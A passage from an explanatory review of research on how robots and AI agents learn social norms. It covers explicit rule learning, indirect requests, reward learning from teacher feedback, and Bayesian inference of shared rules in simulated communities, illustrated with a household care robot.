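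| Second friend: "Do not eat on the bus." | 0.08–0.09 | Eating is forbidden |
| Stranger: "You should eat on the bus." | 0.15–0.16 | Only that eating isn't required |
| Sign: "You can eat on the bus." | 0.52–0.52 | Only that eating isn't required |

One sentence is enough because it gives an interval of 0.90 to 1.00 (first row), whose midpoint, 0.95, is already above the threshold. As with Pepper, the designers decided this in advance.

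Unlike the survey algorithm, Dempster's rule gives the same result regardless of the order of the statements. But it handles disagreement badly. After five statements that split three to two, the interval is only 0.005 wide, because the rule has discarded 99.8% of the combined mass as contradictory. The result depends almost entirely on how many more statements one side has than the other. If 101 people said that eating was forbidden and 100 said it was optional, the system would accept the ban, with belief and plausibility both at about 0.91. That would be reasonable if each speaker were an independent and reliable witness to one hidden fact, but not as a measure of how widely a community shares a norm, which a simple count would put at about 50%.

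### What the tests measured

The first test checked whether the system could recognise a norm. Olson and Forbus assembled 100 sentences that express one, half of them instructions ("You should not eat in the bathroom") and half reports of what people do ("People often sing at recitals"). They wrote some themselves and simplified others from etiquette books and websites. Another 135 sentences expressed no norm and came from simplified encyclopedia articles and one-line stories designed to trigger the rules by mistake, such as "Karli yelled in the library". The system built a frame for all 100 norms and, wrongly, for four of the other sentences.

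In the second test, the system correctly answered all 94 questions about what it had learned. But the questions covered only norms it had just been taught, and the researchers had made sure that the sentences included every verb pattern in their rules. The perfect score shows that the system can store and retrieve a norm, but it is little evidence of how the system would handle the daughter's ordinary speech.

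One of the correct answers also shows the limits of the method. From "Walk in the hallway", the system learned that walking there is required. The speaker presumably wanted nobody to run, but the frame contains nothing about running, and anyone who stood still in the hallway would be breaking the rule.

### "Can you get some noodles?"

People often phrase an instruction as a question or a remark. A customer who tells a waiter "You can bring me some noodles" is ordering noodles, but Companion would use its list of verbs to classify bringing them as optional.

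Wen, Siddiqui and Williams (2020), in *Dempster-Shafer Theoretic Learning of Indirect Speech Act Comprehension Norms*, treat the link between a polite phrase and its meaning as a norm. Each norm states that a given sentence expresses a given intention in a given context, and has an uncertainty interval. They illustrate this with invented intervals for "I could use some water". The interval for the meaning "bring me some water" is 0.9 to 1.0 when the speaker is addressing a waiter, but only 0.35 to 0.65 when the speaker is addressing a training partner at the gym. In the gym, the interval for "I'm thirsty" is 0.75 to 0.95.

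To learn real intervals, Wen and colleagues first asked 163 people online what a speaker might mean by sentences such as "Can you get some noodles?" Then 37 people on a college campus judged five of the sentences. Each person imagined two of four settings (in a restaurant or at a friend's house, working as a waiter or not) and ticked every meaning that fitted from a list of six. The researchers ran the survey algorithm on the answers. The table shows four of the meanings for "Can you get some noodles?" when the listener is a waiter.

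| What the speaker means | People who agreed | Learned interval |
|---|---|---|
| Get me some noodles | 84% | 0.57–0.84 |
| I want to order noodles from you | 62% | 0.45–0.72 |
| May I have some noodles? | 27% | 0.19–0.46 |
| Cook me some noodles | 27% | 0.02–0.29 |

The same number of people chose each of the last two meanings, but the algorithm learned quite different intervals for them, again because later answers count for more.

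The intervals determine which meanings the robot considers, because it keeps a norm only if the midpoint of its interval is above a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, it keeps 115 of the 270 candidates, so it often has several plausible readings and has to ask the speaker what they want. With a threshold of 0.81, it keeps six and asks less often, but all six have the same meaning, "get me some noodles", so the robot would never understand that a friend was merely hungry.

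The higher threshold also removes the norms that depend most on context, because too few people answered about each one. The intervals narrow with the number of answers, to a width of about 0.27 after 37 answers and 0.08 after 74. Each combination of place and role had only 17 to 20 answers, which would leave a width of about 0.5. Even if everyone had agreed, the middle of such an interval would be about 0.75, so no norm for a waiter in a restaurant could reach 0.81. Wen and colleagues had not yet tried the learned norms on a robot.

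### Teachers who give bad norms

A system that accepts whatever its teachers tell it can learn immoral norms. Olson argues that such a learner needs basic moral principles, so that it depends less on who happens to teach it. In *Mitigating Adversarial Norm Training with Moral Axioms*, Olson and Forbus (2023) gave the learner five principles that no teacher can change. They forbid harming someone, treating people unfairly, restricting their freedom and blocking their access to resources, and they require helping others.

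Suppose a teacher insists that kicking dogs is good. The system sets up an imaginary scene in which somebody kicks a dog, and uses its background knowledge to check whether one of the principles applies. A dog is an agent, and kicking an agent harms it, so the ban on harm applies and the teacher's claim has no effect. The system relies on what teachers tell it only when no principle applies.

Olson and Forbus tested this in an "Inverted World". They took 109 acts from studies of moral development and reversed what the teachers taught about each one, so that hitting people and eating with one's fingers were required. A good learner should adopt the reversed table manners but not the rule that requires hitting.

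| Type of act | Correct without principles | Correct with principles |
|---|---|---|
| Moral, covered by a prohibition | 0 of 27 | 27 of 27 |
| Moral, covered by the duty to help | 0 of 7 | 1 of 7 |
| Convention | 75 of 75 | 74 of 75 |

The one convention that the system refused to adopt was talking back to a teacher, which its knowledge base linked to harm.

The system did badly on the duty to help because a general duty doesn't carry over to specific cases the way a ban does. A ban on harm rules out every way of harming, but a duty to help doesn't require any particular way of helping, since one can help by sharing, listening or calling an ambulance. The system therefore had no basis for rejecting a teacher's claim that nobody should help the injured.

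The perfect score on prohibitions also calls for some caution. The system received its lessons as logical formulas, not English sentences. Where earlier studies conflicted on whether an act was a moral matter or a convention, Olson and Forbus chose the label that fitted their principles. They also added concepts by hand when a principle needed one that was missing from the knowledge base.

In a real household, the principles could also block sensible norms. If the nurse says to lock the front door at night because the grandmother wanders, the ban on restricting freedom would rule it out, while the ban on harm might require it. Olson and Forbus welcome such contradictions because they reveal genuine moral dilemmas, but the robot still has to decide whether to lock the door.

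### When a new instruction contradicts an old one

People usually give contradictory instructions because they have changed their minds or thought of an exception. *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2024) gives the example of a sister who says "Do not help me cook" and, weeks later, "Help me cook these vegetables." The 2021 system compares statements only when the behaviour and context are the same, so it would store these two separately and miss the conflict.

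The 2024 paper presents a logic for recording when the speaker made each statement and inferring what follows from it. A ban extends to more specific actions, so a ban on cooking includes cooking vegetables. A requirement extends to more general actions, so anyone who must help cook must also help. When a new statement contradicts something inferred from an earlier one, the logic withdraws that inference.

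| First statement | Second statement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Don't cook vegetables | You must help cook vegetables | Helping is required, but cooking peppers on one's own is still forbidden |
| You must help cook vegetables | Don't cook vegetables | All cooking of vegetables is forbidden, including helping |
| You must cook | Don't cook vegetables | Both hold, so cook something else |

In the last case, the order makes no difference. Many systems resolve such conflicts with a separate rule that the more specific norm wins. Olson and colleagues show that when the more specific norm wins regardless of order, as it does here, the norms did not really conflict.

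A robot that stores explicit norms can change its behaviour as soon as somebody adds a sentence stating a new one. AIhub's *Combining MORL with restraining bolts to learn normative behaviour* (2025) describes an earlier method that uses reward functions to penalise an agent for violating norms and has to retrain it whenever the norms change.

However, the proofs show only that the logic gives the answers its designers intended. Suppose the daughter says "Don't vacuum while she's asleep" and the next day adds "You must vacuum on Mondays." The following Monday, the grandmother is asleep. The two statements concern the same action and their contexts overlap, so the later one overrides the earlier one and the robot must vacuum. If the daughter had said the same two sentences in the opposite order, she would have meant the same thing, but the robot would not have vacuumed.

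### The wording and the spirit

Arnold and Scheutz (2023), in *Understanding the spirit of a norm*, argue that a norm often has a point that a rigid interpretation misses. They direct this objection at methods that learn only from data, such as reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. The objection also applies to a robot that stores sentences. If the ban on eating on the bus exists to keep the seats clean and the air fresh, a diabetic passenger who takes a glucose tablet breaks the wording of the ban without harming its purpose. Another passenger, who rides for an hour with an open tub of fish curry on his lap but doesn't eat any, defeats that purpose while following the wording.

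General principles could in theory excuse the diabetic passenger, because the duty to help outweighs a rule about crumbs, but Olson and Forbus's system could hardly use that duty. Stored exceptions work better, since the driver can add "unless you're ill" and the 2024 logic will handle it. But somebody has to think of each exception first, and an exception only loosens a ban, so the curry would need a separate ban.

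Arnold and Scheutz favour combining common-sense inference with learning from data. This is the most promising of the three answers, because a robot that knew why the rule existed could deal with both passengers without further instruction. But the robot has to infer a purpose that the speaker never stated, and it may get this wrong. If the driver's real concern is a passenger with a severe nut allergy, a robot that assumes the rule is there to keep the seats clean would allow peanuts as long as they made no mess.

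Language models encode a great deal about why people have rules, but they don't always use it, as when some models shut off the stove before checking the alarm. They can already do some of the translation that Olson and Forbus did with hand-written rules, as in the 2026 system that sorts spoken corrections. The translated norms should stay explicit because, as *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning* points out, an agent with explicit norms can cite them to justify what it did, even when the norms conflict.

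### What the teacher has already done

The 2021 system can learn a norm from one example, which is a single sentence. The Baxter needed several judgments about individual objects to arrive at a general rule, but this does not make the 2021 system a better learner, because its teacher states the rule in general form. The friend who says "Do not eat on the bus" has already decided that the ban covers all food and every bus, at any time of day. The designers also supply the vocabulary of actions, places and verbs in which the system can express the rule.

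The teacher also names the context, so Companion never had to recognise a bus or notice that the grandmother was asleep. In the politeness study, an example was one person's set of ticks for a sentence, and the researchers supplied both the settings and the list of possible meanings.

Neither system generalized its norms much beyond the wording it was given. The politeness learner could not use what it learned about one sentence to judge the next. Olson and Forbus write in 2023 that their learner cannot yet extend a ban on smoking from houses to coffee shops. The built-in principles do apply to new cases, such as kicking a dog, but only through links that someone has added to the knowledge base. A robot that knows only "Do not eat on the bus" therefore has no basis for deciding whether it may eat on a tram.

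## Teaching studies: learning norms from demonstrations, instructions and feedback

A friend who says "Do not eat on the bus" states the rule outright, but people at home often teach less directly. The daughter shows the care robot where the towels go, tells it to take the hall instead of the study, or says "No, that was wrong" after it goes through the study. The robot then has to infer what these lessons have in common. Researchers working on this kind of teaching usually represent what the robot learns as a reward function rather than a list of rules.

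### Norms as scores

In its simplest form, a reward function adds up weighted features:

R(*s*) = *w*₁φ₁(*s*) + *w*₂φ₂(*s*) + …

Here *s* is the state of the world, each φ is a feature such as "the robot is in the study", and each *w* is that feature's weight. A negative weight works as a prohibition. Suppose the robot earns 10 points for delivering towels, loses 1 point for every ten seconds it takes, and loses 4 for crossing the study. The route through the study takes ten seconds and scores 10 − 1 − 4 = 5. The route through the hall takes thirty seconds and scores 10 − 3 = 7, so the robot takes the hall.

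That is right while the grandson is doing his homework. When the study is empty, the 4-point penalty should disappear, and the shorter route would have the higher reward, 9 to 7. To represent norms, the reward therefore has to depend on the context *c* as well as the state *s*, written R(*s*, *c*).

To act on these scores, the robot needs a *Markov decision process*, which is a model of the possible states and actions, the probable results of each action, and the rewards. From this model it calculates a *policy*, which gives the probability of taking each action in each state.

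### Working backwards from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning starts from observed behaviour and searches for rewards that would explain it. If the nurse carries the towels through the hall, she accepts a 2-point penalty for the detour, presumably because she thinks the penalty for crossing the study would be larger.

People don't always choose the best action, so many methods assume only that they choose better actions more often:

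P(*a* | *s*) is proportional to exp(β × Q(*s*, *a*))

Q(*s*, *a*) is the total reward a person can expect after taking action *a*, and β measures how reliably people pick the better option. With β at 1, the nurse would take the hall 88% of the time if crossing the study lost her 4 points, and 12% of the time if there were no penalty. Seeing her take the hall once therefore multiplies the odds of a penalty by about 7.

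But many different rewards can explain the same behaviour. A penalty of 300 points would explain the detour even better than a penalty of 4, and so would a slippery floor in the study. More demonstrations of the same detour can't show which explanation is right, but a teacher who reacts to what the robot does can rule some out.

### A starting set of norms and a game to improve it

*A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots* (Malle, Rosen and colleagues, Brown University, 2020) sets out a step-by-step method for the hybrid approach Malle favoured in 2019, in which a robot starts with built-in norms that teaching then improves. Researchers first survey the community where the robot will work to learn which norms apply in each context. They store the answers as a cube whose three dimensions are contexts, actions and deontic force, which runs from −1 (strongest prohibition) to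 +1 (strongest requirement). Each slice of the cube holds the norms for one context and can have its own Markov decision process.

Members of the community then improve these norms by playing a "Norm Learning Game". A teacher tells a simulated nursing robot that it is at the front desk and asks it to deliver a patient's medication. The robot proposes a plan and the teacher corrects it. The robot may have mistaken the context, missed a norm or given a norm the wrong force, and each error needs a different correction.

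The game lets the robot break prohibitions without hurting anyone, so teachers can correct violations that they would rarely see in a hospital where people behave well. It may also remind teachers of prohibitions they would otherwise forget to mention. When Malle and colleagues asked 100 people which norms applied in pictured places, they were generally much slower to recognise prohibitions than requirements. The 2020 paper describes the whole method but does not test it.

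### "Go round" and "That was wrong"

In *Norm Learning with Reward Models from Instructive and Evaluative Feedback* (2022), Rosen, Hsiung, Chi and Malle treat the norms of a context as a reward function and learn it from both instructions and evaluations. A companion report by the same four researchers gives the mathematics. Hsiung, Rosen and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Reward Functions from a Combination of Demonstration and Evaluative Feedback*, have the robot calculate a policy π from its current weights *w* and then adjust the weights to increase

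Σ log π(*a*′ | *s*; *w*) + Σ *f* × log π(*a* | *s*; *w*)

The first sum covers instructions, where *a*′ is the action the teacher named. The second covers evaluations, where *a* is the action the robot took and *f* is the teacher's score for it. A score of +1 has the same effect as an instruction to take that action, and a negative score makes the action less likely.

Suppose the robot is at the study door and can either cross or go round. Let *v* be how much higher it rates going round than crossing, so that its probability of going round is *p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*v*)). With a learning rate of 1, the instruction "Go round" raises *v* by 1 − *p*, and a score of −1 for crossing raises *v* by *p*.

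| Chance of going round beforehand | After "Go round" | After a score of −1 for crossing |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 21% | 11% |
| 50% | 62% | 62% |
| 90% | 91% | 96% |

A robot that is nearly sure it should cross learns little from being told that crossing was wrong, and much more from an instruction. Once it usually goes around, negative feedback has the larger effect. The formula is therefore a reason to instruct a beginner and to give feedback to a robot that is mostly right. If there are more than two actions, the robot also can't tell from negative feedback alone which of the others to take.

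The full system adjusts the weights of features, so a lesson in one place also affects how the robot treats similar places. Hsiung and colleagues tested it on a 5-by-10 grid of cells in five colours, where the robot had to reach a cell of the goal colour while avoiding cells of forbidden colours. All the teachers in the test were programs, although the abstract describes a robot that can learn from humans.

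More instruction tended to reduce norm violations, while more evaluation tended to help the robot reach the goal. The best compromise was a teacher that gave instructions 70% of the time and evaluations 30%, though the exact mix made only a modest difference.

What the evaluations referred to mattered more. Some simulated teachers judged the robot's whole course of behaviour by its long-term results, while the robot treated each score as a judgment of its latest step. Depending on how far ahead it planned, the robot then either reached the goal with many violations or avoided violations but hardly ever reached it. The daughter could cause the same confusion if she said "Good!" because the robot was finally bringing the towels, and the robot took this as praise for having just crossed the study.

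Each condition ran 50 times, and each run had 100 episodes of up to 100 steps. The teacher responded at every step, so a robot could receive up to 10,000 responses in one run to learn the values of five colours. A person could have named the goal and the forbidden colours in a few sentences. In their other paper, Rosen and his co-authors let teachers say which rooms were acceptable instead of how to move through each one. The robot learned faster and performed better, because one judgment about a room replaced many about single steps inside it.

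In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) note that different types of feedback may complement each other but may also bring their own biases. For example, if the daughter scores harshly when she is tired, her instructions may be a better guide than her scores.

### When people instruct and when they evaluate

People choose between instructing and evaluating more systematically than the simulated teachers, which chose at random. In *Calibrated Human-Robot Teaching* (2023), participants taught a simulated healthcare robot by telling it what to do or evaluating what it proposed, and 89.5% used both methods. They adapted their choice to the difficulty of the task, the robot's latest action and its progress so far. Chi and Malle (2023), in *When People Teach a Robot, They Systematically Choose Their Strategies*, add that growing trust in the robot also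 affects the choice.

The choice of teaching method is therefore also evidence, but the formula ignores it. Suppose the daughter gives an instruction after 60% of the robot's serious mistakes and 15% of its minor ones, and otherwise says only "Wrong". An instruction is then four times as likely after a serious mistake as after a minor one, so receiving one is evidence that the mistake was serious, whatever the instruction's content.

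Teaching also changes how people see the robot. Chi and Malle (2024), in *Interactive Human-Robot Teaching Recovers and Builds Trust, Even With Imperfect Learners*, randomly assigned people to teach or supervise a virtual robot that made frequent mistakes at first but almost none by the end of 15 trials. The teachers' trust held up better after the early mistakes, and they took more credit for the improvement than the supervisors did. But the experimenters controlled the robot's behaviour, so some of that credit was probably undeserved.

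*Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, 2026) reviewed 20 studies of robot teaching and found similar misunderstandings. It classified each robot by how often it updated what it knew: never, once after the whole session, at intervals during the session, or after every step. Teachers tend to expect the robot to change as they teach, but none of the robots relied on step-by-step updates alone. Some combined continuous learning with occasional feedback. Others followed a script and learned nothing, yet their gaze and other cues led teachers to exaggerate their demonstrations or adjust their timing.

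The review concerns robot teaching in general, not norms or preferences, and it included no queries of its own, but its point about timing matters for norm learning. If the care robot updates its weights only overnight, the daughter may repeat one rebuke five times in a morning because nothing seems to change. A robot that counted the five rebukes as independent evidence would become far too confident in the norm.

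### Keeping the context apart from the task

The grid had only one set of norms, which applied throughout. To handle changing contexts, an engineer could add every contextual detail to the description of the state, but the number of states would then grow exponentially. At Carnegie Mellon University, Guo, Wang and colleagues, in *Designing Context-Sensitive Norm Inverse Reinforcement Learning Framework for Norm-Compliant Autonomous Agents*, instead gave each norm its own reward function over the task and used the context to decide how much each one counts:

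R(*s*, *c*) = *g*₀(*s*, *c*)R₀(*s*) + *g*₁(*s*, *c*)R₁(*s*) + …

R₀ is the reward for the task, and the other rewards are for the norms. The activation weights *g* are never negative and add up to 1. Suppose entering the bathroom with towels is worth 10 points for the task and −20 under the privacy norm. If the norm's weight is 0.05 when the bathroom is empty, the total is 9.5 − 1 = 8.5 and the robot goes in. If the weight rises to 0.8 when someone is inside, the total is 2 − 16 = −14 and the robot stays out.

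One of their tests shows how much calculation this saves. A robot waiter at a cocktail party moves across a 15 by 15 map, going to guests who want something and avoiding the rest. If each of five guests either wants service or doesn't, there are 2⁵ = 32 contexts. Combining these with the 225 positions gives 7,200 states, and the amount of calculation grows with the square of the number of states. Using six separate reward functions, one for the task and one per guest, takes about 170 times less calculation.

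The saving depends on the robot's actions not changing the context. In a house they often do. For example, vacuuming can wake the grandmother, and then different norms apply.

Guo and colleagues trained their learner on 500 computer-generated demonstrations, each with up to 40 steps in the party test. They compared it with three other inverse reinforcement learning methods, first with a single guest. All four methods learned to serve the guest when needed and to disturb the guest less often when the guest wanted nothing.

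In the second, harder test, a supply car had to help a marathon runner who stopped for a break and keep out of the way when the runner passed by. With one supply point, two rival methods never learned when to keep away, while the new learner made no such errors. With five supply points and 500 demonstrations, the strongest rival helped less often and didn't learn to tell the two situations apart. But in the party test with five guests, that rival also learned the task from 200 demonstrations. It ran faster than the new learner at the sizes tested, though its running time grew exponentially with the number of guests, while the new learner's grew linearly.

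These comparisons probably understate the value of context, because the competing methods' exponential running times suggest that they also included context in the state. A learner that ignored context would have to treat a thirsty guest the same way as a contented guest in the same place, so it could not learn to help one and keep away from the other.

The learner received each guest's status as input and had to work out only what followed from it. Krishnamoorthy (2019), in *A Computational Framework for Norm-Aware Reasoning in Autonomous Systems*, had looked more closely at how a robot should represent context, including whether a person in the room is the owner, a guest or a stranger.

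His system describes the context in logical statements and uses a *decision tree* to find the active norms. The tree checks one feature of the context at a time, such as whether a person is present, and the result determines which feature it checks next. He built one tree from experiments with people that used 11 features. If each feature had two values, a complete table would need 2¹¹ = 2,048 rows, but the tree would never need more than 11 checks. In a simulated kitchen, a fire started on the stove as a child walked in, and the robot used such a tree to decide whether to put out the fire or move the child first.

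A designer can see which feature triggered a norm by reading the path through a tree. This is much harder with the neural network that Guo and colleagues used for their activation weights, but their network learns from demonstrations how strongly each norm should count. With a tree, someone has to set those priorities separately.

### How much a feature matters

Contexts also change by degrees. A robot can pass close to a cold stove, but should keep some distance from a warm one and stay well away from a hot one. Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025), in *Context Matters*, argue that the person's concern for safety is the same in all three cases and only the importance of distance changes. A robot that learns this relationship once can use it in other tasks.

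One method replaces each feature, such as distance from the stove, with a *calibrated feature* that also takes the rest of the state into account. To learn it, the robot shows a person two states and asks in which one it better respects that feature. If the stove is off in both, for example, the person can call them equal even if the robot is two steps away in one and ten in the other. The robot then asks which states the person prefers overall, to learn how much distance from the stove matters compared with, say, distance from the laptop.

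With simulated users, the method needed only a tenth as many preference questions as competing methods to learn an equally accurate reward. With only five to ten preference questions, it was up to 15% more accurate. These counts exclude earlier questions, which numbered 100 when one feature depended on context and 300 when three did. The competing methods had the same number of early questions, but of a different kind. In the tests with one context-dependent feature, the researchers also told the new method which feature it was. Its lead was smaller when all three features depended on context.

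Twelve people then taught the robot how far to keep a utensil from a person and from a stove. Each answered 50 practice questions and 100 questions about each distance. Their ratings of the result levelled off between 50 and 100 questions. The study was about personal preferences, and the answers did differ from person to person. Six people had broadly the same preference about distance from a person, while the other six had five different preferences among them. To learn a household norm, a robot would need to ask several people and find out which preferences they shared.

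The three systems therefore ask different things of a teacher:

| | Coloured grid | Party and marathon | Calibrated features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Norms | Norms | Preferences |
| One example | An instruction or score for one step | A complete demonstration | A comparison of two states |
| Number used | Up to 10,000 per run | 100 to 500 | Over 100 or over 300 in simulation; 200 per person, plus practice |
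| Supplied by researchers | The five colours | The features and separate norms | Three features per task |
| How it identified context | Only one context | Given as an input | Learned from the state |
| What carried over | Other cells of the same colour | New runs of the same task | New preferences using the same features |

None of them comes near a three-year-old who learns from one demonstration, though they also start without the child's experience of rules.

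### Can a large enough gain outweigh a prohibition?

All these systems turn norms into numbers, and a large enough gain can outweigh any finite penalty. In the towel example, if the delivery is urgent, every ten seconds might add a penalty of 3 points instead of 1. The total penalty is then 9 points for the hall and 3 + 4 = 7 for crossing the study, so the robot disturbs the grandson. Interrupting his homework may be acceptable, but the same calculation could send the robot into an occupied bathroom.

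Krishnamoorthy allows such trade-offs by treating norms as soft constraints, which an agent may break if it accepts the sanction, as a driver may speed and risk a fine. This suits some norms, but a family that forbids the robot to enter an occupied bathroom does not mean that it may enter if it accepts a penalty. Making every penalty infinite would not help, because the robot could then no longer rank two conflicting norms, for example when it hears someone fall at night.

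A single score also does not show why an action is wrong. The penalty is 4 points whether the household forbids crossing the study, the grandson merely dislikes it or the floor is slippery. Malle and colleagues similarly object that ordinary reward functions do not distinguish personal preferences from community norms.

One approach is to use explicit constraints alongside the reward. In *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*, Scheutz and Little use expert demonstrations to learn which actions may be obligatory or permitted in certain states, then force the agent to take the obligatory ones. The agent takes these actions whatever the reward for the alternatives, and it has fewer possibilities to explore. However, it can mistake a demonstrator's habit for an obligation. If the nurse always uses the hall because she likes the view, the robot could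 learn that it must use the hall, and no reward could then override that requirement.

Malle and colleagues suggest giving each norm a separate weight and treating efficiency as another norm, with a weight of 0.3, for example. The robot would receive a penalty for each violation but no reward for compliance, since otherwise it could collect endless rewards just by not doing forbidden things.

If the robot adds up the separate weights, three mild demands of 0.3 each would still outweigh a prohibition of 0.8. Malle and colleagues therefore also allow for a hard threshold that determines when the robot must consult a supervisor before trading one norm against another.

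With a separate weight for each norm, a robot can identify which norm it broke, as it can with explicit rules. But neither a weight for privacy nor a stored sentence about it includes the purpose of privacy.

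## Simulated communities: inferring shared rules from what others do

For most of its first week, nobody teaches the care robot anything, but it can still learn norms by watching the nurse, the daughter and the grandson go about their day. A norm applies to everyone in the house, while desires differ from person to person, so the robot can combine what it sees different people do.

Suppose 30% of people always leave the study to take a phone call because they like privacy, and the rest leave only if there is a norm against talking there. If the robot sees the nurse leave three times, that behavior is 1 / 0.3, or about 3.3, times as likely with the norm as without it. The second and third calls add no evidence, since a nurse who likes privacy would leave every time even without the norm. If the nurse, the daughter and the grandson each leave once, their behavior is 1 / 0.3³, or about 37, times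 as likely with the norm. A robot that was initially 20% confident in the norm would become 45% confident in the first case and 90% confident in the second.

In *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, Zhi-Xuan Tan and Desmond Ong built a model of this reasoning and compared it with the judgements of 200 American adults. In one story, a diner leaves a tray on the table and a stranger may ask for it to be returned. In the other, a pedestrian drops some paper in the street. Some participants estimated the probabilities the model needed, such as how likely a diner is to return the tray despite not wanting to, if there is a norm. Tan and Ong then used Bayes' rule to predict how strongly other participants would believe in the norm after seeing how people behaved. As the model predicted, belief in the norm fell when somebody broke it and rose again when a bystander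 objected.

The best version of the model, in which norms affect both what people want and what they do, had an average correlation of 0.94 with the participants' answers. But in the tray story, a version without norms did exactly as well. Leaving norms out made a clear difference only in the litter story, where the correlation fell from 0.93 to 0.77. Many participants were also sure of the norm before they saw anyone act. The study is therefore fair evidence that people revise their belief in a norm roughly as Bayes' rule requires, but it doesn't show how few observations they need to learn a new one.

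### An orchard with rules

In 2019, Tan and Ong cited only two simulation studies of how agents infer norms, one by Savarimuthu and colleagues (2010) on obligations and one by Cranefield and colleagues (2016), who used Bayesian methods. Oldenburg and Tan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, took up the Bayesian approach in a more demanding world, where agents have to plan many steps ahead. (This is the same Tan who worked on the tray study and the Baxter robot.)

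Their agents live on a grid and collect apples worth 1 point each. Apples grow back faster near unpicked apples and more slowly as a river fills with dirt, which agents can clean up. Each agent has its own marked territory and an appearance that shows its role as a cleaner, farmer or "egalitarian".

The norms in this world are explicit rules, either prohibitions or obligations. A prohibition specifies an action and a result that the action must not have. For example, an agent must not move onto a cell that holds an apple and lies in somebody else's territory. An obligation has a trigger, a goal and a deadline. For example, once the river is more than 30% dirty, a cleaner must clean it within 20 steps.

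An agent normally plans how to collect apples and counts each broken prohibition as a loss of 1 point. When something triggers an obligation, the agent stops pursuing apples and plans the most efficient route to the obligation's goal that breaks no prohibition. If several obligations are pending, it handles them in the order they arose.

An agent that is unsure which norms exist can obey every norm it considers at least 95% likely and ignore the rest. Alternatively, it can draw a set of norms at random, in proportion to its beliefs, obey that set for 10 or 15 steps, and then draw again. Random drawing leads the agent to try out norms it is unsure about.

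### Ten passed-up apples

After each action by another agent, the learner compares how likely that action was with the norm and without it. Oldenburg and Tan started every candidate norm at a probability of 0.05, or odds of 1 to 19. If an agent would comply 95% of the time with the norm and do the same thing 50% of the time without it, each compliant action multiplies the odds by 0.95 / 0.5 = 1.9. The norm's probability then reaches 57% after five such actions, 94% after nine and 97% after ten, which is past the 95% threshold. A violation multiplies the odds by 0.05 / 0.5 = 0.1, so it cancels between three and four compliant actions.

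Those two percentages are invented. The actual learner calculates its own by planning as if it were the other agent. Like many methods for learning rewards, it assumes that agents choose better actions more often, in proportion to exp(*Q*). For example, an agent can either take a neighbour's apple or leave it. Without the norm, taking the apple is worth 1 point more if we ignore later consequences, so the agent would leave it 27% of the time. With the norm, the 1-point penalty cancels the apple's value, so the agent would leave it 50% of the time. The ratio is 1.86, so it again takes ten passed-up apples to get past 95%. If the cell has no apple, the norm doesn't change the agent's plans, so the learner learns nothing from seeing the agent walk past.

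The learner can therefore infer a prohibition from agents who never break it, because it knows how much every agent wants apples and sees each apple an agent leaves behind. Similarly, the care robot can learn something when the grandson doesn't play the radio in the study only if it knows that he wanted to.

The learner also assumes that everyone else already knows the norms, so it doesn't have to work out what each agent believes about them. This assumption misleads the learner when the others are guessing too.

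### Believing in thirteen norms when there are five

In the main test, one learner watched three experienced agents, one in each role, for 300 steps. The experienced agents were certain of five norms, including the ban on taking apples from other agents' territory, a ban on eating too many apples, the cleaner's duty to clean the river and the farmer's duty to pay the cleaner in apples. The learner had to find these five among 68 candidates, which Oldenburg and Tan generated by combining features such as dirt, territory and role. The table gives averages over 13 runs. The last column is estimated from the other two.

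| Steps watched | Real norms that the learner found (recall) | Learned norms that were real (precision) | False norms learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 25% | 47% | about 1 |
| 150 | 57% | 43% | about 4 |
| 225 | 79% | 34% | about 8 |
| 300 | 83% | 32% | about 9 |

By the end, the learner therefore believed in about 13 norms, of which four were real. As it watched more, it found more real norms, but it picked up false ones even faster. It did no better in communities with fewer norms. When there was only one real norm to find, precision fell to 6%, and by the same estimate the learner again believed in about nine false norms. With two to four real norms, it believed in 11 or 12 false ones.

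Oldenburg and Tan inspected the runs and found two main causes of this over-learning. One is that the learner mistook facts about the world for norms. For example, it inferred that agents may not move when the river is more than 55% dirty, but the river never got that dirty because the agents kept cleaning it. Similarly, a care robot might infer a ban on cooking fresh fish on Mondays because nobody in the house does it, when the actual reason is that the fishmonger is closed.

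The other cause is that the learner updates each norm separately, as if it were the only one in force, so the same evidence counts in favor of every overlapping rule. This avoids comparing every possible combination of 68 norms, of which there are 2⁶⁸, or about 3 × 10²⁰.

Suppose the care robot sees people keep quiet ten times in the study while the grandson is working. One candidate norm forbids noise in the study, and another forbids noise near anyone who is working. Each starts with a probability of 5%, and each of the ten observations favours it by 1.9 to 1, so a robot that updates them separately ends up 97% sure of each. A robot that considered them together would recognise that either norm alone explains the silence. If having both norms would make people no quieter than having one, it would be 98% sure that at least one exists, but only 51% sure of each. It would still know to keep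 quiet while the grandson works, because both norms require that, but it would not know whether it could vacuum the study when he was out.

Some of the learner's false norms do no harm because they follow from the real ones. The list contains the cleaner's duty at seven levels of dirt, from 30% to 60%, but a cleaner that must act whenever the river is more than 30% dirty must also act when it is more than 40% dirty. Likewise, the ban on taking a neighbour's apple implies eight narrower bans that apply only when few other apples are nearby. Believing these implied norms, which make up at least 14 of the 63 candidates counted as false, would not change an agent's behaviour, so the precision figures make the learner look worse than it is. However, the list also contains wider rules, such as a ban on ever entering anyone else's territory, which would needlessly keep an agent off its neighbours'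 empty land.

Agents can also infer false norms without a supplied list. In *NormGym* (2026), language-model agents described in their own words the rules they had inferred. Of the rules in Claude Opus 5's final beliefs, 43% were spurious and another 29% were generic points about the task. The most common spurious rules concerned zones or regions.

The learner also missed a real norm. After 300 steps, its average confidence that the farmer had a duty to pay the cleaner was only 0.4. The farmer had to run after the cleaner to hand over the apples and often failed, and the learner tended to take these failures as evidence that there was no such duty. With the invented percentages used above, belief in a norm rises in the long run only if people follow it more than 78% of the time. Belief in a duty that people manage to fulfil 75% of the time would therefore end up close to zero, even though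 75% is well above the 50% that the learner expects by chance. If the daughter is supposed to be home by six to relieve the nurse and traffic delays her every fourth day, the robot would decide that she has no such duty, whereas a person would notice that she was hurrying.

### From one generation to the next

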